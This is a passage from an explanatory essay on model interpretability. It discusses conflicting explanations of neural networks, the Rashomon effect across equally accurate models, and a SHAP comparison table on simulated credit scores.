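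This doesn't resolve the conflict in the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately kept the purpose and level of detail the same. Describing a neuron as computing "both" and describing it as computing "only the first" are different claims about the same neuron.

On a more pragmatic view, the conflict matters only if it affects what someone wants to do. Several descriptions may be equally good for predicting or controlling a network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that start from different basic quantities and make identical predictions. The carry map in Llama is useful in this sense because it lets researchers change the model's answers reliably, but it would still be wrong to tell someone that this is how the model adds.

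The model's calculation is therefore a poor candidate for a canonical explanation. There is only one full record of it, but that record doesn't pick out any reasons. Simpler descriptions do, but more than one can pass the tests that researchers currently use. Internal evidence can still show that a description is false, such as the claim that the first-match program compared "nice" with "very good".

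### Different models with the same accuracy

A different kind of variety arises across models, because many models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate while relying on different evidence. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. A *Rashomon set* contains the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

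Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, distinguish three things: how many good models there are, how often they make different predictions, and how often they rely on different evidence for the same prediction. They trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in chance factors, such as starting weights or the order of training examples. To compare evidence, they applied the same explanation method to pairs of networks that had predicted the same class for the same input.

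Networks with similar accuracy could still rely on different features. On tabular data, though less clearly on images, changing the starting weights generally produced the least agreement about which features matter most. Yet it often produced smaller Rashomon sets (fewer good models) than the other chance factors did, so a smaller set doesn't mean more agreement. Apicella and colleagues caution that their importance scores don't show how the networks work internally.

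Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, found significant disagreement in models that predict a car's actions from a traffic scene. They compared 100 tree-based models, all within 2% of each other in performance, and 32 neural networks. They suggest that ambiguity is inherent in the problem and not just a result of how people build the models. The problem may be ambiguous, since the data don't determine which features a good model must use, but any one of these models could still have an unambiguous explanation.

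An example from Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, makes the difference clearer. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores with a known formula, trained five kinds of model to predict them with low error, and used SHAP to estimate how much each feature contributed. Here are the true values and the estimates for three of the models:

| Feature | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Convolutional network |
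|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Length of credit history | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| Share of credit used | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| Missed payments | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 25.4 |

The disagreement is fairly mild. Inquiries ranked first and credit history second in all five models, and the order of the other two features changed in only two. Li concludes that finite data can't show which explanation reflects the truth. By "truth" Li means the relationships in the data, so the random forest's 35.8 for inquiries counts as an error, since the formula gives 37.5. But 35.8 may be exactly right as an explanation of the random forest. The forest learned a slightly different formula, and a method that reported 37.5 would be describing the data instead of the model.

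Comparing models therefore can't show whether one fixed model has one explanation. Suppose two models rate the amber ale's aroma as good. If one responds only to "lovely" and the other only to "caramel", their explanations differ, but each model has exactly one minimal sufficient subset. If either word is enough for both models, their explanations are the same, but each model has two minimal sufficient subsets.
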